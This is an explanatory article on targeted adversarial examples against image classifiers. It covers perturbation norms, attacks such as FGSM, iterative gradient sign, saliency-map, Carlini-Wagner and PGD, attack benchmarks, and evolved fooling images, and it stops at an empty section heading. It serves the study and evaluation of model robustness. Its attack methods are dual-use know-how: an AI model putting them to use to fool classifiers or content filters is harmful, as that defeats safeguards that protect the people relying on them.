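# Targeted adversarial images and the 2010s research on adversarial examples

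## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean to target one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. An attacker changes the pixels of a picture of a dog so slightly that nobody would notice, and an image classifier that correctly labelled the original labels the new version "ostrich". The attack is targeted if it succeeds only when the model gives the particular wrong output the attacker chose, and untargeted if any wrong output will do. The source class is the one people see in the picture (here, dog), and the target class is the one the attacker wants the model to report (ostrich).

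Research on such inputs began with spam filters around 2004, reached deep neural networks for images in 2013, and then grew very fast. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) counted more than 3,000 new papers on attacks and defences since their earlier survey, which covered work up to 2018.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour picture has three numbers per pixel. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one label from a fixed set. In a neural network, the function is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers called weights, adds some constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Training adjusts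 the weights until the network labels most of the training images correctly.

The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the logits for cat, dog and car are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is "cat". Papers on adversarial examples call the highest probability the classifier's confidence, but it is only a rescaled score and need not match how often the classifier is right. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input, so even a picture of television static gets a label.

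The gradient with respect to the pixels is a list with one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which a chosen quantity, such as the logit for "dog", rises as that pixel gets brighter and the others stay fixed. If the entry is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Training adjusts the weights on fixed images, using the gradient with respect to the weights. An attacker uses the pixel gradient to adjust the image and leaves the weights unchanged.

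The attacker needs the model's weights to compute that gradient exactly. An attacker who has them works in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not know the model's internals and can at most send it images and read the labels or scores it returns. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that every attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on images of animals. They place a grey-box setting between the two, where the attacker typically knows the kind of model but neither its weights nor its training data.

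Five collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

- MNIST: small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9.
- SVHN: digits again, but cropped from colour photographs of house numbers.
- CelebA: more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, with labels for traits such as hair colour and glasses.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs in ten classes, among them frogs, ships and trucks.
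- ImageNet: a large collection of photographs, which classifiers usually sort into 1,000 classes.

### How large is a change?

The perturbation is the difference between an altered image and its original. Most papers limit the size of the perturbation an attacker may use to a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), and measure that size with one of three norms. For example, if an image's three pixel values change from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the perturbation is 0, +0.3 and −0.4.

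- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed: 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel: 0.4.

The choice of norm determines which changes the attacker may make. An L-infinity budget of 0.4 would have let the attacker change the first pixel as well, without using more of the budget. An L0 budget of 2 would have let the attacker turn the two altered pixels fully black or white. All three norms are proxies for whether people still see the same picture, which is harder to measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric captures this perfectly, and use the three because most earlier work had used one of them.

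### The two problems as optimisations

Write x for the original image, r for the perturbation, C for the classifier's label and y for the correct class. The untargeted problem is:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to C(x + r) ≠ y, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

For the targeted problem the attacker picks a class t other than y:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to C(x + r) = t, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

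When Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they posed the targeted problem. It differs from the untargeted problem by only one formal condition, but the two can differ widely in practice. ImageNet has separate classes for "tabby" and "Egyptian cat", and an untargeted attack succeeds if it moves a photograph from one to the other, an error that would alarm few people. A targeted attack might have to get the same cat classified as a fire engine. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful, since anyone with a targeted attack can run it on every wrong class and keep the closest result.

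The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on how the target class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner therefore report separate figures for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest wrong class. On ImageNet, they approximate the last two by trying 100 of the 1,000 classes. A success rate for targeted attacks means little unless the paper also says how the targets were chosen.

There is a second way to set up both problems. Instead of looking for the smallest change that works, the attacker fixes the budget and looks for the most confident error within it. Biggio and Roli write it with the class scores. In the untargeted case, the attacker maximises the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct one:

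maximise (max over j ≠ y of zⱼ) − z_y subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

In the targeted case it is the target's lead over its nearest rival:

maximise z_t − (max over j ≠ t of zⱼ) subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

They argue that it is a misconception to think adversarial examples must be minimal. The smallest change that fools a classifier is a good measure of how sensitive it is, but a real attacker who could make larger changes would do so, and a security test should too. That seems right for security, and it explains why papers with different aims report numbers that are hard to compare.

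The terms can also be confusing, because Biggio and Roli use "error-specific" for what nearly everyone else calls "targeted" and reserve "targeted" for attacks aimed at a particular user or set of inputs.

### Three kinds of generative model

A generative model makes new images instead of labelling existing ones. Three designs matter here.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks that train together. The generator G turns a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Training adjusts D to raise the following quantity and G to lower it, where E stands for an average:

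E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. They prove that with unlimited capacity, the best possible generator produces images with the same distribution as the real ones. The discriminator then can't tell the two apart and gives every image a 1/2 probability of being real. The "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" (GAN) refers to this contest during training, not to adversarial examples, although a GAN can be used to make them.

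Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread, from which the model draws a latent vector, and its decoder turns that vector back into an image. The training loss has two parts, which the tutorial *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) traces to the original equations. A reconstruction term penalises outputs that differ from the input, and a regularisation term keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution. Because of the second term, one can draw a new vector from that distribution and decode it into a plausible new image. A VAE also takes images as input, so an attacker can give it altered ones.

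A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. The version in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) has a fixed process that adds noise and a learned process that reverses it. After t steps of the fixed process a training image x₀ has become

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where ε is here pure random noise (not the budget) and aₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0, until almost nothing of the picture is left. A network learns to undo one step at a time. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the learned step over and over. The starting noise has as many numbers as the image itself, whereas the latent vector of a GAN or a VAE is usually much shorter.

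### Four attacks that are easy to confuse

**Altering an existing image.** The attacker starts with a photograph and a limit on how much it can change, then solves one of the problems above. If the change is small enough, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the original label is still correct. Most of the literature is about this attack.

A fooling image is an unrecognisable image that the classifier assigns to the target class with high confidence. The attacker does not care what it looks like to people, and it may resemble static or a regular pattern. It has no source class, so no label would be correct, and the classifier's error is its high confidence. A perturbation budget does not apply because there is no original image to measure from.

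An attacker can also use a generator to make a new, realistic image. The attacker searches for a latent vector that the generator turns into an image that people see as the source class and the classifier assigns to the target class. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example, which is any image that people recognise and the model labels wrongly, whether or not it is close to an existing image. Akhtar and colleagues use the term only for generated images. Their general definition of an attack requires that people would accept the image as showing the right class. When altering a photograph, an attacker can easily meet this requirement by keeping the norm of the change small. A generated image has to be checked by people, so the success rate depends on their judgement.

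**Attacking a generative model itself.** The previous attack used a generator to fool a classifier. Here the generative model is itself under attack, and there may be no classifier at all. For instance, the attacker alters the image that goes into a VAE so that the decoder outputs a different picture, one the attacker chose. Because the target is a picture rather than a class, the attack can succeed to different degrees, depending on how closely the output resembles that picture.

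### Before deep networks

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter was naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight for or against spam and adds up the weights. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words, and the game's costs limited it to 20. The spammer's best plan was to add the words that counted most strongly towards legitimate mail. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. A second filter, which Dalvi and colleagues designed to counter this spammer, missed 93. That recovery depends on the generous assumption that the spammer and the filter's designer know each other's costs, and that the designer also knows the spammer's plan. When the simulated game ran for many rounds, the filter's results kept swinging between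 two values, because words that stopped working in one round became useful again in the next.

Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* soon dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and gave algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it. For some years researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would resist attacks better. Biggio and Roli recount that Šrndić and Laskov built a non-linear detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and found that their most aggressive attack worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov credited the detector's non-linearity, but the attack they used was suited to linear classifiers.

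In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017) built an attack on non-linear classifiers that follows the gradient of the classifier's score, within a limit on the total change. They aimed for confident errors because a small shift of the decision threshold would correct a marginal one. In a demonstration on MNIST, a support vector machine (an older kind of classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can) classified an altered "3" as a "7", though the image looked only faintly like a 7. A more realistic test used malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any. Five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but this was because their score was nearly flat across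 large regions, so the gradient gave the attack no direction. Adding a term that moved the file towards known legitimate ones overcame this problem.

All these experiments had two classes, so the only possible error was the one the attacker wanted, and targeted and untargeted attacks were the same. The distinction began to matter with networks that choose among a thousand labels. Szegedy and colleagues came to those networks from outside security. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest changes that would alter an image's label, expecting to see the object's shape or background change. The changes they found were almost invisible. They called the altered images adversarial examples and found one for every image they tried. AlexNet, the network whose 2012 ImageNet result had set off the rise of deep learning in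 computer vision, labelled every altered picture in one set of photographs "ostrich". Some altered images were also misclassified by networks other than the one used to make them.

Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still labeled 51% correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth as large, computed against a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero.

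## How is an existing image altered so that a classifier reports a chosen class?

The attacks in this section all work in the white-box setting, where the attacker can use the pixel gradient to decide which pixels to brighten or darken. For a linear classifier, the attacker can do this by hand.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The attacker wants to close the gap between the target's logit and the source's. The weights that govern this gap are the target's weights minus the source's, here w = (2, −1, 1, −2). On the original image the gap is −0.9, so the source class leads. A perturbation r changes the gap by

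w · r = 2r₁ − r₂ + r₃ − 2r₄

If the attacker may change every pixel by at most e (an L-infinity budget), the most effective attack changes each one by the full e. Pixels 1 and 3 go up by e, pixels 2 and 4 go down by e, and the gap rises by 2e + e + e + 2e = 6e. The two classes tie when e is 0.15, and the target leads by 0.3 when e is 0.2.

The smallest change that ties the classes under the L2 norm alters each pixel in proportion to its weight. That change is (0.18, −0.09, 0.09, −0.18), with length 0.9/√10, or about 0.285. The sign step of 0.15 is slightly larger by this measure, with an L2 norm of 0.3, although its largest single change is smaller. An attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible (the L0 norm) would raise the first pixel by 0.45 and leave the rest alone, provided that pixel can be brightened by that much.

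In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of w, but it changes as the image changes. A step that looks right at the original image may be wrong after the image has changed slightly, and the attacks below differ mostly in how they deal with this.

### L-BFGS: a search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest L2 change that would produce the target class t. An optimiser can't work directly with the condition "the label must be t", because the label stays the same until it suddenly flips. They replaced the condition with a penalty, the cross-entropy loss for the target class. This is −log pₜ, which is large when the model gives the target a low probability and near zero when the model is almost certain of it. The attack minimises

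c · ‖r‖ + lossₜ(x + r), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how heavily the optimisation penalises changes to the image. If c is too high, the perturbation stays too small to change the label, while a value that is too low gives a larger perturbation than the attack needed. The attacker therefore repeats the optimisation with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that produces the target class. The optimiser, box-constrained L-BFGS, is a general-purpose method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and can keep each variable within fixed limits.

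For a convex loss, this would find the smallest change that produces the chosen class. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the attack may find a change that works even though a smaller one exists.

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. On 64 ImageNet photographs it averaged 0.0065 for AlexNet, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white. On MNIST, an average distortion of 0.058, equivalent to an L2 norm of about 1.6 over 784 pixels, reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero. The same reduction required 0.065 for a somewhat larger network and 0.14 for a linear classifier trained with a very strong penalty on large weights, but that linear classifier got 20% of test images wrong without any attack.

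However, each image needed a series of full optimisations, which was too slow for generating new adversarial examples at every step of training.

### The fast gradient sign method: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step. They argued that networks behave almost linearly around an image, so the best perturbation for a linear model should also do well against a deep one. That perturbation is the sign step of the four-pixel example, with the gradient of the loss in place of w. They stated it in untargeted form, which raises the loss of the correct class y. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, set it beside the targeted form, which lowers the loss of the target class t:

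- untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ loss_y(x))
- targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ lossₜ(x))

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels, and sign replaces each entry by +1 or −1.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the step is the most damaging one possible within its budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a step of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Against a deeper network on MNIST, the same step caused errors on 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Against another network, a step of 0.1 caused errors on 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images. Their best-known picture is a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled "gibbon" after an invisible change. The attack was untargeted, so they had not chosen that label in advance.

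The targeted form does much worse. Carlini and Wagner tried it on ImageNet with a random target for each image and whatever step size worked, and it reached the target for 2% of images. It never succeeded when the target was the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

Adding a third class to the four-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the third class's logit trails the source's by only 0.3, and its weights minus the source's are (1, −2, 2, −1). The targeted step still raises pixels 1 and 3 and lowers pixels 2 and 4. This raises the third class's logit relative to the source's by 6e, the same amount as the target's, so the third class stays 0.6 ahead of the target at every step size. As the step grows, the model switches from the source to the third class and never reports the target.

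### The iterative least-likely-class method: many small steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They also wanted more interesting errors than one breed of sled dog mistaken for another, so they chose as target the class that the model gave the lowest probability for the original image. For a picture of a dog this might be an aeroplane. The update is

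x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ lossₜ(xₖ)))

where Clip moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget, and also keeps it between black and white. They set α to one brightness step out of 255. With ε at 16, the attack took 20 steps.

In the three-class example, small steps solve the problem. At first all four pixels move as before. After each has moved by 0.05, the third class overtakes the source. The gradient then pushes pixels 2 and 3 the other way, because their earlier changes favored the third class, while pixels 1 and 4 continue in the same directions. At (0.25, 0.05, −0.05, −0.25) all three classes tie, so any budget somewhat above 0.25 is enough for the target class to win.

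Kurakin and colleagues ran the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a later Google classifier. The one-step method roughly halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest limit they tried, 2 brightness steps per pixel. Raising the limit hardly reduced accuracy further until about 32 steps, when the noise was also starting to make the images hard for people to recognize. The least-likely-class method made the model misclassify most images at small limits. Kurakin and colleagues counted any wrong label as an error, so their results don't show how often the model reported the chosen class. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, targeted iterative steps made the classifier report a randomly chosen ImageNet class for 99% of images and the least likely class for 98%.

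### The saliency-map attack: few pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, whereas gradient-sign attacks change nearly every pixel slightly. The attack computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class's output changes with each pixel, and uses it to score pixels by how much they raise the target class's output while lowering the others'.

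The published attack changes pixels in pairs. For a pair p and q, let A be the total rate at which the two pixels raise the target's logit, and B the total rate at which they raise all the other logits. The attack considers only pairs with A > 0 and B < 0, picks the one with the largest −A · B, and sets both pixels to an extreme value. It then recomputes the rates and repeats until the model reports the target or the number of changed pixels passes a limit. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Examples* gives the same rule for single pixels, rejecting any pixel that lowers the target's score or raises the others' overall.

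Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early digit classifier, with MNIST images. LeNet classified the altered image as the chosen digit in 97.10% of attempts, and the attack changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. Altering each image took less than a second.

Carlini and Wagner criticise the scoring rule for treating all the other classes alike, even those with no chance of winning. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, the attack does not change it, even though doing so would bring the target closer to winning. The search over pairs also grows with the square of the image size. An ImageNet picture of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 values, so each step must examine about 70 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack at that size, and without the pairs its success rate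 fell sharply.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the search for the smallest change and rebuilt it piece by piece. They wanted to test a defence called defensive distillation, which the earlier attacks had failed to break. Their L2 attack minimises

‖r‖² + c · f(x + r), where f(x′) = max( (max over j ≠ t of zⱼ) − zₜ, −κ )

With κ = 0, the function f is the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the target's logit, and it falls to zero once the two are equal. The optimiser then only has to make r smaller. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's logit is higher than all the others by at least κ, so the classifier makes the error with more confidence.

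In the two-class version of the four-pixel example, when c is below 0.18, the optimal change is too small to tie the classes, because a larger one would add more to the distance term than it removed from the classification term. At 0.18, the solution is the smallest change that ties the classes, with length 0.285. In a real network the threshold differs from image to image, so the attack finds it by binary search, trying 20 values of c with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each. In a test on MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations.

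They chose f by experiment from seven candidates. Three that used softmax probabilities reached a random MNIST target in only 44% to 55% of trials, while the logit margin always succeeded. One of those three penalized an image until the target's probability exceeded one half. Near the original image that probability is almost zero and almost flat, so the search makes progress only if c is very large, and the average value that worked was about a million. Closer to the boundary between the classes the slope is much steeper, and the same c makes the distance term negligible. Logits avoid this problem because the target's logit rises almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial one.

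In Carlini and Wagner's tests, cross-entropy, the loss used in the L-BFGS attack, succeeded every time, but its perturbations were 25% to 29% larger than those from the logit-margin loss. They call it the worst of the seven losses they compared, a harsher judgement than their figures support.

A second change removed the need for an optimiser that can handle limits on the pixels. The attack searches over a new variable v, one per pixel, and sets

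x + r = ½(tanh(v) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so any standard optimiser works. The change of variables mattered less than the choice of f. With the logit margin as f, clipping pixels back into range after each step gave an average distortion of 3.41, compared with 3.47 for the change of variables.

The attack also tries several random starting points near the original and rounds the result to the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store. Rounding can undo very small perturbations, a problem most earlier papers had ignored.

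The L0 and L-infinity norms needed their own procedures. The L0 norm counts changed pixels and has no useful gradient, so the attack runs the L2 version, freezes the changed pixel that contributes least to the result at its original value, and repeats until it can no longer produce the target class. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, and when an optimiser reduces that change, another pixel's change becomes the largest. The attack therefore penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fall below it.

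Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks on 1,000 images from each collection, with a random target class for each image. The table gives the mean size of the successful perturbations and, in brackets, the success rate. An attempt counted as a success if the classifier reported the target class, however large the change to the image.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
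| Saliency map, using logits | L0 | 56 (100%) | 58 (100%) | could not run |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) | 410 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 1.76 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) |
| Fast gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | L-infinity | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

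The largest improvement was in how few pixels had to change. Under the L-infinity norm, the iterative method was already nearly as good and ran about ten times faster. Carlini and Wagner also write that changing the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to give an ImageNet picture any desired label. That is a change of one brightness step in 255, or 0.004, but their average for a random target was 0.006, so the claim seems slightly too strong for a typical target. A change of one or two brightness steps is still invisible.

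### Projected gradient descent

Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), used a method that is very close to Kurakin's. In its targeted form the update is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇ lossₜ(xₖ)))

where Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the budget by the nearest point inside it. Under the L-infinity norm, projection is the same thing as clipping each pixel. Under the L2 norm it shrinks the whole perturbation: if the budget is 0.3 and the perturbation has grown to 0.4, the attack multiplies every entry by 0.75. (The L2 version also usually steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign.)

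Projected gradient descent differs from Kurakin's method mainly by starting at a random point within the budget. Kurakin's method always starts at the original image, where the gradient may point in an unhelpful direction or be close to zero. With random starts, the attacker can run projected gradient descent several times and keep the best result, so one bad start is less likely to decide the outcome.

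Unlike the Carlini-Wagner attack, the method needs no search for c, but one run shows only whether it can reach the target within a given ε. To find the smallest ε that works, the attacker has to run the method again with different values.

### Why a chosen class is harder to reach

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so the smallest targeted change is at least as large as the smallest untargeted change. How much larger it is depends on the other classes. In the three-class example, a sign step just over 0.05 causes some error, because the third class scores only slightly below the source class. Without the third class, a step of 0.15 would make the target's score equal to the source's. With the third class present, the attacker needs a step of more than 0.25, because the target must score higher than every other class, and a change that raises its score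 relative to one class may lower it relative to another.

The cost on real networks shows in how Carlini and Wagner's own attacks did on ImageNet:

| Goal | Pixels changed (L0) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 48 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| A random class | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| The least likely class | 5,200 | 2.22 | 0.01 |

All nine success rates were 100%. For a strong attack, then, a harder target requires a larger perturbation but doesn't lower the chance of success. Even the 5,200 pixels are only about 6% of the picture. With the one-step method, by contrast, success fell from 100% for any wrong class to 2% for a random class and zero for the least likely one. A low targeted success rate may therefore be due more to the attack than to the model.

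The number of classes also matters. On MNIST, which has ten digit classes, the average L2 change needed was 2.60 for the hardest target and 1.36 for the easiest. The changes that turned a 7 into a 6 were the most visible.

### How researchers compare attacks now

By 2025 there were too many attacks to try them all, and papers measured them in incompatible ways. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into fixed-budget attacks, such as projected gradient descent, and minimum-norm attacks, such as L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner, which look for the smallest change that works. A success rate at one budget is hard to compare with a median perturbation size, and papers also give some attacks more computing time than others.

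Their benchmark, AttackBench, gives every attack the same number of queries (forward and backward passes through the model) and records the best perturbation it finds along the way. For each attack it plots robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly, against the budget. The lowest values that any tested attack achieves form a reference curve. If S is the area under an attack's curve, S* the area under the reference curve, and S₀ the area that would remain if no attack ever worked, the attack's optimality is

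(S₀ − S) / (S₀ − S*)

A score of 1 means the attack matches the best known result at every budget. A better perturbation may still exist, because the reference comes from the same pool of attacks.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks, with images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one public software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A researcher who used the weaker implementation could easily conclude that a vulnerable model is robust.

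In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several minimum-norm attacks into an ensemble and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. They built the ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack, or longer run of an attack, that gave the largest gain in optimality per query. They chose the mixture on 17 adversarially robust models, tested it on 13 others, and compared it with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks that has become the standard test and reports robust accuracy at a single limit on perturbation size.

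With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 models under the L2 norm and on 10 under L-infinity. At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the ensembles found at least as many errors on all 13 models under L2, and on one ImageNet model they cut robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L-infinity they did so on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The better argument for measuring the whole curve is that model rankings depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places.

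Both benchmarks count any wrong label as a success, so neither shows which attack is best at reaching a chosen class. The ensembles still use targeted attacks as a search method. Scionis and colleagues aim runs at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and accept any error that results, since aiming at a particular class can find errors that a general push away from the correct class would miss. Their procedure, which could have left these runs out, gave them about 43% of the queries under L0 and 39% under L2 in the largest ensembles, but none under L1 (the sum of all the absolute changes) and less than 1% under L-infinity.

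A fair comparison also depends on how the change is spread across pixels, which an L1 budget leaves open. In the two-class version of the four-pixel example, raising the first pixel by 0.45 ties the classes with an L1 total of 0.45. Raising the first pixel and lowering the fourth by 0.225 each has the same total and the same effect, but halves the largest change. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested this on real networks by capping each individual change as well as the total. In all 18 combinations of attack, standard model and image collection, some cap of at most 32 brightness steps preserved at least 95% of the attack's success, and the median largest change fell by 80%. These results required applying the cap during the search. Trimming a finished perturbation instead gave success rates up to 88 percentage points lower.

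In two of the 18 cases, the capped attack succeeded more often than the uncapped one. In one of them, APGD fooled an ImageNet model on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 67.25% with a cap of four brightness steps. The uncapped attack could have used any perturbation that respects the cap, so it must have missed some that would have worked.

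## Can an image with no recognisable content be classified as a chosen object?

All the attacks described so far start from a picture of something and try to stay close to it. An attacker who drops both requirements only needs an image that the classifier assigns to the chosen class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found it easy to make patterns that people could not recognise but that AlexNet labelled as particular objects, often with more than 99% confidence. They had been evolving an image to match each ImageNet class, and had hoped that the results would look like the objects.

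### Evolving an image for every class

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a collection of candidates, changes some of them at random, and keeps the changed versions that score better. It uses no gradient, so the attacker needs only the scores that the classifier returns. Nguyen and colleagues used a variant called MAP-Elites, which works on all the classes at once. It keeps an archive with one place per class, and each place holds the image that has so far received the highest probability for that class. The algorithm repeats three steps:

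1. Pick an image from the archive at random, copy it, and change the copy at random.
2. Run the copy through the network and read off its probability for every class.
3. Wherever the copy beats the current holder of a class's place, put the copy there instead.

An image can therefore be selected for a class it was not bred for. Within one run, the images for three kinds of lizard ended up with similar patterns, as did those for three breeds of small, fluffy dog.

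The effect of a random change on an image depends on how the algorithm stores the image. The direct encoding stores the value of each pixel. These values start out random, and each changes independently, with a probability that begins at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images look like television static.

The indirect encoding stores each image as a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, which takes a pixel's position (x, y) and returns its colour. Evolution alters the network's connections, its weights and the function at each node, which can be a sine, a Gaussian, a sigmoid or a straight line. Because one formula sets every pixel's colour, the images tend to be regular. A Gaussian has the same value at x and −x, so passing x through one makes the left half mirror the right. A sine of y gives bands that repeat from top to bottom. CPPNs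 can also produce recognisable images. On the website PicBreeder, visitors breed CPPN images by choosing which ones have offspring. AlexNet's first label for these images was often related to the name the breeder had given them.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
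| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

On MNIST, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, static never got a high score for most classes, but it reached 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000.

The CPPN images did much better on ImageNet in a quarter of the generations. According to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs that it labelled correctly. A filter that rejected answers below about 87% confidence would therefore have discarded roughly as many correctly labelled photographs as evolved patterns.

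Dogs and cats were the exception, with low scores across many classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, both based on ImageNet having far more classes of dogs and cats than of cars. The first is that the network has seen more of these animals and may have learned them better, in which case more training data would make networks harder to fool. The second is that similar classes make a high score harder to reach, since a pattern that scores high for "Japanese spaniel" must also score low for "Blenheim spaniel". Targeted attacks on photographs face this second difficulty too when a third class is close by.

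### What the patterns contain

The CPPN images contain some features of their target classes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the "starfish" mixes orange with a watery blue, the "baseball" is white with red stitches, and the "remote control" has rows of buttons. On MNIST, images classified as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, and different runs produced different features for the same class.

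Many of the patterns repeat one element. CPPNs tend to produce repetition anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it affected the score by removing some of the copies by hand and running the images again. In many cases the network's confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it, even though a real remote control, for example, has a limited number of buttons. The researchers conclude that the network had learned small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects. The experiment fits that conclusion, but the small drops suggest that a few copies were already enough for high confidence.

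### Retraining with a class for fooling images

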